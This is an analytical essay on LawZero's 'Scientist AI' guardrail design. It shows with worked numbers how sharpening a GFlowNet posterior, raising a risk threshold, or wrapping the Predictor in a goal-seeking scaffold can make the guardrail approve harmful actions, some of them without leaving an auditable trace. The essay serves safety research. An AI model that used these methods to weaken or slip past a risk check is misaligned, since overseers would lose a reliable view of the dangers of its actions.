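*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories, which are sets of statements linked by cause and effect. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. Ideally, that probability is an average over all the theories, weighted by each theory's probability given the data. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

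They suggest GFlowNets as one way to train both parts. The reward would be a theory's prior probability times its likelihood (the probability of the data given the theory), so β = 1 gives the posterior. Another GFlowNet could propose experiments, favoring those expected to distinguish between the rival theories. So far, researchers have used these methods only for short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than the largest language models.

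The safety argument relies on every question having a "unique correct probability". If several answers satisfied the training objective equally well, a hidden process in the network could select among them based on their effects on the world. The one known exception is a question that assumes something with zero probability. Any answer to such a question is mathematically acceptable, so a proposed guardrail would reject it.

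In a passage on using extra computation to find good explanations while answering a question, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note that changing a GFlowNet's temperature is one way to turn it into an approximate optimizer. They present this as a useful ability and don't discuss how a lower temperature would affect the averaged probabilities.

### Three theories about one action

Suppose the system has to judge whether an action is safe, and three theories remain plausible. Theory A has a posterior probability of 0.6 and gives no chance of harm. Theory B has a probability of 0.3 and puts the chance of harm at 1%. Theory C has a probability of 0.1 and puts it at 90%. The averaged risk is

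0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.093

or 9.3%, and nearly all of it comes from theory C. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 1% would block this one. With a reward exponent β, each theory's weight is its posterior probability raised to the power β, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

| β | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Averaged risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 30% |
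| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.41% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 94% | 5.9% | 0.07% | 0.12% |
| Argmax limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The guardrail stops blocking the action at about β = 2.5. At β = 4, the reported risk is 75 times too low. In the argmax limit, the system reports no risk, although theory C, which predicts harm, still has a 10% probability given the evidence. The system allows the action because the exponent removed that theory, not because the action serves any goal of the system.

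Sharpening raises the estimated risk if the most probable theory is the one that predicts harm, but this rarely changes the guardrail's decision. If the leading theory has a probability of 60% and the threshold is 1%, sharpening can turn an approval into a block only if that theory's own risk estimate is between 1% and about 1.7%, because any higher estimate would already have pushed the average over the threshold. No such limit applies to turning a block into an approval, so sharpening can make the guardrail approve an action that is almost certain to cause a disaster according to a minority theory.

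Bengio and colleagues (2025) also consider a stricter rule that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible interpretation of the safety rules makes it harmful. The same rule could apply to theories. If "plausible" means a weight of at least 5%, theory C counts as plausible at β = 1 but not at β = 2, so this guardrail would fail at a lower exponent than the averaging guardrail.

### Why the average matters

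Bengio and colleagues (2025) claim that averaging over theories is one of the design's main safety advantages. Ordinary training methods can settle on one of several equally good explanations, and the resulting confidence is arbitrary if another of those explanations predicts harm. The paper compares this to the difference between reward maximization, which can settle on one good policy, and reward matching, which looks for all of them. Raising β moves the theory generator from matching towards maximization.

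*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, is a non-technical overview from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded. It describes a system with two theories that explain all past observations equally well. The system averages over both and has no drive to run an experiment that would decide between them. An exact tie like this remains a tie at any exponent β, but if the theories had probabilities of 51% and 49%, the first would get 98% of the weight at β = 100.

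Failing to find a theory has a similar effect to sharpening the posterior until that theory has almost no weight. If the network never discovers theory C and divides its weight between A and B, the estimated risk is 0.33%, which is also below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that training can miss whole groups of good theories. As a partial remedy, they would give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so that it at least evaluates those.

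Underfitting can shift the estimate in the other direction. An early GFlowNet for molecules achieved an exponent of 0.58 instead of its target of 1. If a theory generator fell short by the same amount, the estimated risk in this example would be 16%. That error is on the cautious side because C, the theory that predicts harm, is the least probable. If the most probable theory predicted harm instead, underfitting would lower the estimate.

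### Sharpening only the evidence

A theory's reward is prior × likelihood, and a designer could raise the whole product or just one factor to a power. Raising the whole product gives (prior × likelihood)^β, as in the table above. As β grows, sampling concentrates on the single theory with the highest posterior probability. Raising only the likelihood gives prior × likelihood^β, which treats the data as if every observation had occurred β times. As β grows, sampling then concentrates on the theory that fits the data best, whatever its prior, as long as it isn't zero.

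The two can have opposite effects on the estimated risk. Here are two ways the three theories could have reached the same posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The likelihoods are relative values, since only their ratios matter.

| | Priors of A, B and C | Likelihoods of A, B and C | Risk at β = 4, whole reward | Risk at β = 4, likelihood only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data favor A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 3, 1, 0.2 | 0.12% | 0.02% |
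| Data favor B and C | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.75, 2, 2 | 0.12% | 22% |

In the second case, theory C started with a low prior and the data made it more probable. Counting the data four times raises its probability further, from 10% to 23%. A setting described only as "β = 4" could therefore hide or exaggerate the danger, depending on which part of the reward the exponent applies to.

The effect of an exponent also depends on the amount of data. If one theory gives each of 1,000 independent observations a probability 0.1% higher than another theory does, the data favor it by a factor of 2.7. Raising the likelihood to the power of 10 increases that factor to about 22,000. A modest difference in fit that should leave both theories plausible then nearly rules one out.

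Raising the whole reward to a power β greater than 1 also strengthens the preference for simple theories. In the 2025 design, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. At β = 4, the same ten bits divide the theory's weight by about a trillion. Bengio and colleagues (2025) rely on this kind of penalty to make theories with hidden instructions or goals improbable, and a higher β would suppress those theories further. But it would equally suppress a complicated theory that correctly described a danger.

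The system also cannot compute the likelihoods exactly. Bengio and colleagues (2025) expect the inference machine to estimate them, and to underestimate those of theories that take a lot of computation. If it gave theory C half its correct likelihood, C's weight relative to the other theories would be half its correct value at β = 1 and a sixteenth at β = 4. Sharpening a posterior over theories therefore amplifies errors in the reward, as it does with a proxy reward for molecules.

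### Splitting a theory into several descriptions

At β = 1, it makes no difference whether the system treats a theory as one object or as several equivalent ones. If the generator can write theory A in ten ways, each with probability 0.06, they still add up to 0.6. At β = 4, their combined weight before rescaling is 10 × 0.06⁴, a thousandth of the 0.6⁴ that a single description would have. Theory B then gets 97% of the total weight, and the averaged risk is 2.1% instead of 0.12%. The guardrail therefore blocks the action again, even though the evidence and the threshold are the same.

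Only an exponent of 1 avoids this problem in general, because raising numbers to any other power before adding them doesn't preserve their sum. With any other exponent, the answer depends on how finely the designer divides the theories. A formula with a fixed β still gives one answer for a fixed list of theories, but the prior and the data alone no longer determine that answer.

Theories are likely to have equivalent descriptions in practice. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), part of LawZero's later formal work, represents causal models as programs and notes that many programs can express the same model. Sharpening a distribution over those programs would favor a model whose probability is concentrated in one program over an equally probable model whose probability is spread across many.

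### What sharpening does to the three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three pillars. Affordances are the actions a system can take to change the world, goal-directedness is its capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, and intelligence is its ability to learn and to reason from what it knows. Each is a matter of degree, and they argue that a system must have all three to pose the main loss-of-control risks. The Scientist AI is supposed to have great intelligence, few affordances and no goals.

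Raising β doesn't add affordances, because the inference machine still only returns probabilities. It also doesn't add memory, which they consider necessary for pursuing a goal over time. Whether it adds a goal depends on their definition of goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. In their example, a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) has no preference when it learns from the data alone, but it has one if its designer counts errors on one category twice as heavily.

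By this test, sharpening a posterior doesn't create a goal. The exponent gives two equally probable theories equal weight, whatever they imply about the future. Theory C lost weight in the example because it was improbable, and it would have lost just as much if it had predicted that the action would save lives. A designer who reduced C's weight because it predicted harm would break this symmetry.

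At a high exponent, the theory generator behaves much like a reward maximizer, but its actions are steps in writing a theory. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that such a system's environment is a fixed dataset inside a computer. Their system improves its score by changing its own parameters, whereas an agent trained on real-world rewards does so by changing the world.

Agency therefore depends on what the reward measures, while the exponent β only determines how strongly the system favors high reward. If the reward measures fit to existing data, a high β makes the system overconfident in the best-fitting theories. The same β produces something close to an outcome maximizer when the reward depends on what happens after the system acts. Even at β = 1, a reward for outcomes gives the system a preference among them, though a weaker one.

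### Questions that ask for plans

The distinction is harder to maintain when someone asks the system for a plan. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that sampling highly probable plans might mimic reward maximization, even though the system has no formal reward for success. The sharpening formulas show when this would happen.

Suppose a user asks which plan a company followed, given that it reached its sales target. The company followed either an ordinary plan, which has a prior probability of 99.9% and succeeds 30% of the time, or a ruthless plan, which has a prior probability of 0.1% and succeeds 99% of the time. Each plan's posterior probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by its chance of success, so the ruthless plan gets 0.33%. This is an ordinary prediction about companies that reach their targets.

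Raising the whole product to the power of 4 makes the ruthless plan even rarer, at about one in 8 billion, because so few companies would have tried it. Raising only the chance of success has the opposite effect:

| Exponent on the chance of success | Probability of the ruthless plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 10 | 99.4% |

With an exponent of 10, the system effectively switches to finding the plan most likely to work. Its answers depend on an outcome in the world, and anyone who carries them out supplies the affordances the system lacks. If all plans had the same prior, sharpening the whole product of the prior and the success term would also favor the plan most likely to succeed. The risk is therefore greatest when the prior doesn't distinguish normal from extreme behavior, or when the designer sharpens only the success term.

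### LawZero's case for a predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues (2026) give a formal argument for the part of the system that assigns probabilities, which they call the Predictor. They start by changing the training data. For example, a web page that claims a product is safe becomes a record that a certain source made this claim on a certain date. The Predictor has to infer separately whether the product is safe. This change is meant to make the Predictor explain what people wrote instead of imitating them, including their goals and lies.

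The second requirement is consequence invariance. The training process must not reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers therefore can't choose between saved versions of the network by how well they performed after release. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of an action, including the effects of publishing its own forecast. But training rewards it only for matching the probabilities that follow from the existing data, so it has no incentive to bring about any particular consequence.

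Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator, which supplies ideas, much more freedom and accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments. A neutral estimator, which corresponds to the Predictor, then gauges how likely the statements in those arguments are to be true. They compare this setup to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy checker can use a powerful prover without trusting it.

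Bengio and colleagues (2026) then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm above a limit chosen by the designers. Their main theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest fraction of randomly initialized Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction among Predictors with a similar loss.

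If C is finite, the proof takes a few lines, but showing that C × R is small is difficult. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to make 100 wrong judgments for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They argue that C should also be small, because consequence-invariant training gets no direct signal about which Predictors are dangerous.

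Nobody can yet compute C or R directly. The proof also doesn't show that the exact posterior is safe behind a guardrail. That is a separate assumption, since many individually acceptable answers could together cause serious harm. The paper doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

### Whether the argument needs β = 1

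Consequence invariance does not require an exponent of 1. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define it formally using shuffles of possible futures that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answer to any question equals its answer to the shuffled version of that question. They prove that the exact posterior has this property and note that a Predictor that gives the same answer to every question has it too.

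A sharpened posterior also has this property, although the paper doesn't discuss this case. By this definition, a Predictor at β = 4 is as indifferent to outcomes as one at β = 1. The shuffles don't change the past, which in the paper's framework includes the theories and the data, so each theory's weight stays the same, as does any power of that weight. Sharpening the final answers instead of the theories also preserves the property, because equal probabilities remain equal after the same calculation.

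The argument for accuracy does require β = 1. The paper requires the training loss to reach zero only at the exact posterior. Another condition, epistemic caution, rules out answers much more confident than the exact posterior. For example, a Predictor fails it at the 5% level if it gives a probability below 2.5% where the posterior gives more than 5%. At β = 4, the Predictor in the three-theory example fails because it gives 0.12% where the posterior gives 9.3%. A sharpened Predictor is non-strategic but badly calibrated, so it isn't "honest" as the paper uses the word, which requires both properties.

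The theorem holds at any exponent, but the reasons for expecting a small bound disappear. The estimate of 10^−20,000 treats mistakes as separate events that would have to coincide, but sharpening gives them a common cause. If theory C predicts harm in 10,000 different situations, removing C lowers the estimated risk in all of them at once, so the mistakes are coordinated without any planning in the network.

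If the sharpened posterior is dangerous by the paper's definition and a developer makes it the training target, successful training would produce a dangerous Predictor nearly every time. The left side of the inequality would then be close to 1, so C × R would have to be at least that large, and the theorem would offer no reassurance. The paper's simpler argument, that with unlimited training the Predictor becomes safe as it approaches the exact posterior, would also fail, because the Predictor would approach the sharpened posterior instead.

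Choosing an exponent could reintroduce feedback that consequence invariance forbids. If a developer raised β because the released guardrail was blocking too many profitable actions, the new training target would depend on the consequences of earlier answers. Under the paper's rules, the developer could not use deployment results this way but could choose β by its fit to a fixed dataset.

### A sharp generator with an unsharpened estimator

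Separating the generator from the estimator limits the damage sharpening can do, but only if the generator still proposes the theories that matter. In the 2026 design, the generator, called the Explainer, suggests hidden facts that might bear on a question. The estimator, called the Predictor, judges how probable they are, and the system can average its answers over several sets of suggestions.

Suppose the Explainer samples the three theories at β = 4 and the system then corrects their weights to match the exact posterior. Theory C appears about once in 1,378 samples, so a batch of 100 misses it 93% of the time. When that happens, the system can't give C any weight, and it would report a risk of 0.33%. An Explainer at β = 1 would miss C in only about one batch in 38,000.

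This is an inference from the design, and its importance depends on how much the answer relies on the Explainer's samples. The Predictor can also answer directly, and that answer might reflect theory C even if no explanation mentions it. But the inference implies that an untrusted generator can cause harm by leaving out an improbable argument, even if it produces no false ones. A designer could reduce this risk by asking the generator specifically for theories in which the action does harm and letting the estimator assign their probabilities.

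### The boundary between predicting and acting

Critics of question-answering AI have long doubted that a predictor can be kept separate from an agent. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke pointed out that such a system influences the world through the people who read its answers, so one can regard it as an agent that acts indirectly. Bengio and colleagues (2025), who cite them, accept that the influence is real but argue that it becomes dangerous when the system selects answers for their effects, which its training is designed to prevent. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, so that the forecast doesn't depend on its own influence.

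A related objection is that a system that wanted its forecasts to come true could try to make the world more predictable, and acquiring resources would help with that. Bengio and colleagues (2026) reply that training does not reward their Predictor for future accuracy, because its training data are fixed and its loss measures only the distance from the posterior given those data. This reply is strong against a goal that training directly rewards, but weaker against one that arises inside the network by accident, where they have to rely on the argument that such networks are rare.

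Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to deal with, and sharpening can make the problem worse. Suppose the chance of a bank run rises linearly from 20% when the published forecast is 0% to 80% when the forecast is 100%. The only accurate forecast is then 50%, because publishing it makes the chance of a run 50%.

Now suppose the system raises the odds of each answer to the power of 4. A forecast of 50% is still consistent, but so are forecasts of about 99.6% and 0.4%. After the high forecast, the true chance of a run is about 80%, which the system sharpens back to 99.6%. After the low one, the true chance is about 20%, which it sharpens to 0.4%. Choosing between these two forecasts therefore changes the chance of a run by about 60 percentage points. Without sharpening, the system would not have this choice, because 50% would be the only consistent forecast. In this example, the other two appear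 once the exponent β exceeds about 1.7.

The LawZero papers allow for several self-consistent forecasts, which can occur even without sharpening. Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave the choice among them to the surrounding software, which must follow explicit, auditable rules, such as picking the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits the least about the future. They acknowledge that accurately answering questions about a forecast's effects remains an open problem.

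Consequence invariance doesn't rule out every form of steering either. In one example from Bengio and colleagues (2026), a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't drive the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. But it can drive the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The property therefore protects against a preference only when the world has a suitable symmetry. Bengio and colleagues add that the property is difficult to test from a system's behavior.

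Critics also argue that a useful AI must run experiments, call tools and adapt to results, so purely passive systems would lose out to agents. Bengio and colleagues (2026) answer that ordinary software around the Predictor, which they call a scaffold, can do those things under explicit rules. They admit that the complete system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't, and they leave the safety of such systems to future work. Their reply preserves the claim that the Predictor isn't an agent, but that claim may well not cover the product people use.

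For this reason, *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one layer in a larger system. In its example, an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The paper calls the Scientist AI and system-level checks complementary because overlapping guardrails can catch each other's failures.

In a system of this kind, the scaffold supplies a goal, and an overconfident Predictor can fail to stop it despite having no goal of its own. Suppose the scaffold tries many patches and keeps the most effective one that the Predictor approves. If sharpening has removed the theory under which the most effective patches are dangerous, the Predictor approves them and the scaffold chooses one.

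## Who sets the exponent, and which limits hold

A Predictor becomes overconfident in this way only if someone has made its target too sharp. The developer who sets β can do this, but several other people can also sharpen a system's output, some without leaving a trace.

| Who | What they change | Access they need | Record they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the reward | The scale and shape of R(x) | Reward code | The reward code, but no entry for β |
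| Developer | β, or its range, during training | Training code and computing power | A settings file, if someone keeps it |
| User of a temperature-conditional network | β for each request | The network's β input | Nothing in the weights, but perhaps a server log |
| Author of a search schedule | β from one round to the next | Search code | The schedule, but the values used only if the code logs them |
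| Anyone with a scorer | Which samples to keep | Samples and their scores | The number of requests, if someone else runs the network |

### Sharpness hidden in the reward

A network trained on R(x)⁴ at β = 1 has the same target as one trained on R(x) at β = 4. An auditor who checked only the β setting would mistake the first network for one that samples in proportion to R(x).

The method of combining several scores also affects sharpness. *RxnFlow*, open-source software by Seo, Kim and colleagues that designs molecules along with the reactions for making them, lets users reward both drug-likeness and predicted binding by either multiplying the two scores or taking their weighted average. If one molecule scores 0.8 on both and another scores 0.4 on both, the first gets twice the reward of the second under the average but four times as much under the product. When the two scores rise and fall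 in proportion, as here, switching from the average to the product has the same effect as doubling β.

### How public code handles the setting

Developers can start from a public library such as *gflownet* (2022), from the drug-discovery company Recursion. It includes ready-made tasks, such as a reproduction of the 2021 molecule experiments and a temperature-conditional sampler for small molecules. The README recommends an example task to start with and suggests that users may want to edit the default settings in its code. The README gives no default exponent and no upper limit.

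Other libraries make the settings easier to change. *GFlowNet*, by Hernandez-Garcia, Saxena and colleagues, uses the configuration tool Hydra. The *logit gfn* code, which accompanies Kim and colleagues' paper, has a command-line option for the distribution of β during training.

Seo and colleagues do give a range. They offer downloadable networks trained with "temperature=U(0,64)", or values drawn uniformly between 0 and 64. Despite the label, the number is almost certainly the exponent β. If it were a true temperature, 98% of the training values would make the target flatter than a proportional sampler's, which would be of little use for finding drugs.

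torchgfn's *Conditional GFlowNets*, a guide to another public library, uses temperature as its first example of a condition that a network can take as input. The user supplies the condition as one argument in the call that draws samples. The guide's examples use values between 0 and 1, and it advises developers to compare the samples with the target at five points in that range, including both ends. It mentions no cap. If a developer mapped 0 to β = 1 and 1 to β = 64, a user who entered 2 would be asking for β = 127, which none of the recommended checks would cover.

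A condition can also identify the task, so a user may choose the reward as well as the sharpness. One of the RxnFlow networks takes a protein structure from the user and generates molecules that should bind to it, with no further training. The README lists options for the protein, the output file and the number of samples, but none for β, so changing the exponent would probably require editing the code.

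A cap in any of these programs would mainly prevent mistakes. Recursion's library and RxnFlow both use the MIT licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute the code. RxnFlow also contains a copy of Recursion's library, and *SynFlowNet* (Cretu, Harris and colleagues) builds on the same code. If Recursion added a cap, existing copies would not have it unless their owners updated them.

### Schedules and large batches

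Kim and colleagues tested an annealing schedule that gradually raises β during the search. Whoever writes such a schedule chooses how β changes overall, but the exponent used for any particular object is recorded only if the code saves it.

A schedule could also adjust β based on results, for example by raising it until the average proxy reward reached 0.99. In the example with a million molecules at reward 0.9 and a dozen at reward 1, a schedule with a perfect sampler would stop at about β = 128, where nine in ten samples come from the dozen. If the proxy overrated the dozen, the schedule would have concentrated the samples on the proxy's errors, at an exponent nobody had chosen.

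A user can select the best of many samples without access to β. Seo and colleagues report that their network takes 0.06 seconds per molecule even on an ordinary processor, excluding scoring time. RxnFlow can also save each molecule with its reward, so the user only has to sort a file.

### Comparing the limits

A developer can control sharpness in several ways, but most of them work only while the developer runs the network and users send it requests.

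| Limit | What it stops on a hosted network | What remains after the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training at one fixed β | Requests for a different β | Users have to retrain or select |
| Refusing β outside the trained range | Extreme requests | Protection against mistakes |
| Publishing the achieved exponent | Nothing directly, but outsiders can compare systems | A description of the original network |
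| Filtering outputs by density ratio | Heavy concentration in a single request | Nothing, if users skip the filter |
| Capping the reward before training | Concentration on the very highest scores | The cap, until someone retrains the network |
| Keeping the scorer private | Selection with the developer's own score | Little, because the weights reveal approximate scores |

Training at a single fixed exponent β removes the input that a user could turn up. It also simplifies testing, since the developer can test the same distribution that users will sample from. However, networks trained this way often fit sharp targets worse than temperature-conditional ones.

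Once the weights are public, anyone with a reward function can train the network further at a higher exponent. RxnFlow users can start from a published network through one setting, and the default run for a new docking target is 1,000 rounds of 64 molecules. Seo and colleagues use this further training to adapt a network to a different reward. Raising the exponent on the old reward might take less training, though a very sharp target distribution would bring the usual training instability.

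Refusing exponents outside the trained range prevents users from sampling at values nobody has tested. But the trained range isn't necessarily safe, because researchers choose it for performance, and an exponent's effect depends on the rewards. With the million molecules at a reward of 0.9, a perfect sampler at β = 64 would draw one of the dozen only 1% of the time. With the million at 0.8, it would draw one of the dozen 95% of the time. To set a safe limit, a developer would have to find the exponent at which the true value of the samples starts to fall, and set the limit below it.

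Even a well-chosen limit on the exponent needs a limit on the number of requests as well. When 1% of samples come from the dozen, a user who draws 69 samples and keeps the best has an even chance of getting at least one of the dozen.

The achieved exponent β measures how sharply a network samples its own reward, but outsiders will find it hard to interpret without the reward's scale. A developer could instead publish β × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of log R over all objects the network could build. Replacing R with R⁴ multiplies σ by 4 and divides the β needed for the same target by 4, so the product stays the same. If log rewards follow a normal distribution over a trillion objects, sampling freezes when this product reaches about 7.4.

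The product β × σ can still understate concentration when a few objects have much higher rewards than the rest. In the example with the dozen molecules, it is only 0.04 at the crossover, where those twelve already make up half the samples. A developer would therefore also need to publish a direct measure of concentration, such as how often two independent samples are the same object.

**A cap on the density ratio.** A hosted service could use a filter to keep the density ratio, meaning an object's probability relative to some harmless base distribution, from exceeding a maximum K. For each sample x, the service would estimate the network's probability of producing it, p(x), and release it with probability

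min(1, K × u(x)/p(x))

where u(x) is the base probability. Otherwise it would return nothing. The chance that a request returns x is then p(x) times this factor, which can't exceed K × u(x).

For the same million and dozen at β = 107.5, the unfiltered sampler draws one of the dozen half the time. With the filter, using uniform sampling as the base and K = 1,000, a request returns one of the dozen 1.2% of the time, one of the million 50% of the time and nothing otherwise. These figures are an inference from the mathematics. The guarantee depends on accurate estimates of p(x) and covers only one request. A user who made 100 requests would have a 70% chance of getting at least one of the dozen.

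The developer could instead cap the reward before training. If 1% of all possible objects reach the cap, and the network has learned its target, none of them can be more than 100 times as likely as under uniform sampling, whatever exponent a user enters. This limit still partly holds after the developer releases the weights, because the network never learned which of the capped objects scored higher, so a user would need another scorer to concentrate sampling further.

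Keeping the reward function secret makes it harder for others to select or reweight samples, or to retrain the network. Some projects can't keep it secret because it is already public. Cretu and colleagues, for example, import their reward model from a file in the same repository as the network.

Keeping the reward function secret offers little protection once the model's weights are public. A well-trained GFlowNet gives higher-reward objects higher probabilities, so anyone who can calculate p(x) can rank objects by reward without seeing R(x). The ranking is only as accurate as the network's fit, but a rough ranking is enough to select from a large batch.

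A hosted network can also reveal its top molecules, because a user could find them by counting repeats. At the crossover, each of the dozen would appear about 42 times in 1,000 samples, while hardly any of the million would appear twice. At lower exponents there would be few repeats, so secrecy protects a flatter sampler better than a sharp one.

### Operators who want an agent

These limits assume a developer who wants to prevent excessive sharpening. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that some operators may deliberately deploy dangerous AI systems because they don't understand how large the risk is, accept it for profit or a malicious purpose, or want superintelligent machines to replace humanity. They add that competitive pressure can make developers less careful, which raises the risk of accidents.

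An operator with the weights could turn a Scientist AI into an agent while leaving the Predictor at β = 1. The operator could write a new scaffold that repeatedly queries the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal and carries out that action. The guarantees that Bengio and colleagues (2026) give for the Predictor don't cover agents built around it.

When the Scientist AI serves as a guardrail for other agents, Bengio and colleagues (2025) leave people to set the threshold for acceptable risk. Changing that threshold can have much the same effect as changing the exponent. In the earlier example with three theories, an operator could get the action approved by raising β above 2.5 or by raising the threshold from 1% to 10%.

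An audit of the scaffold would find a change to the threshold more easily than a sharpened posterior. In the 2026 design, the scaffold applies the threshold through explicit criteria, whereas the Predictor would learn a sharpened posterior in training, leaving the scaffold's code unchanged. To detect the sharpening, an auditor would also need the training target or a set of test questions whose correct probabilities were already known.

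A second guardrail might not help either. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest using another instance of the Scientist AI to withhold predictions that would influence the world unacceptably, such as a forecast that could swing an election. But if both instances came from the same sharpened training, they would tend to leave out the same improbable theories.

### What a rule would have to measure

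Bengio and colleagues (2025) address policymakers as well as developers. They invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for careful evaluation before taking a potentially catastrophic risk of unknown likelihood. Their precedents are geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. For a temperature-conditional network, the same principle would mean testing, before release, every β that users can enter and the kinds of selection they are likely to use.

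Research practice is some way from this. Kim and colleagues write in their impact statement that their work has no specific consequences that need emphasis. That is reasonable for their own experiments, where they design small molecules and short genetic sequences. But a network that used the same input to control how it sampled theories for a guardrail would need a separate assessment.

A legal limit on β would be easy to avoid. If a rule allowed exponents up to 10, a developer could define the reward as R(x)¹⁰ and train at β = 10, which gives an exponent of 100 on R(x). A limit on the density ratio would close this loophole, because the ratio depends on what the system outputs and not on how the developer writes the reward. The rule would have to name the base distribution, since a developer who could choose it freely could make almost any sampler comply. It would also have to cover the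 whole system, including any selection after sampling. If the weights are public, that selection happens on the user's computer, where the developer can't measure or stop it.
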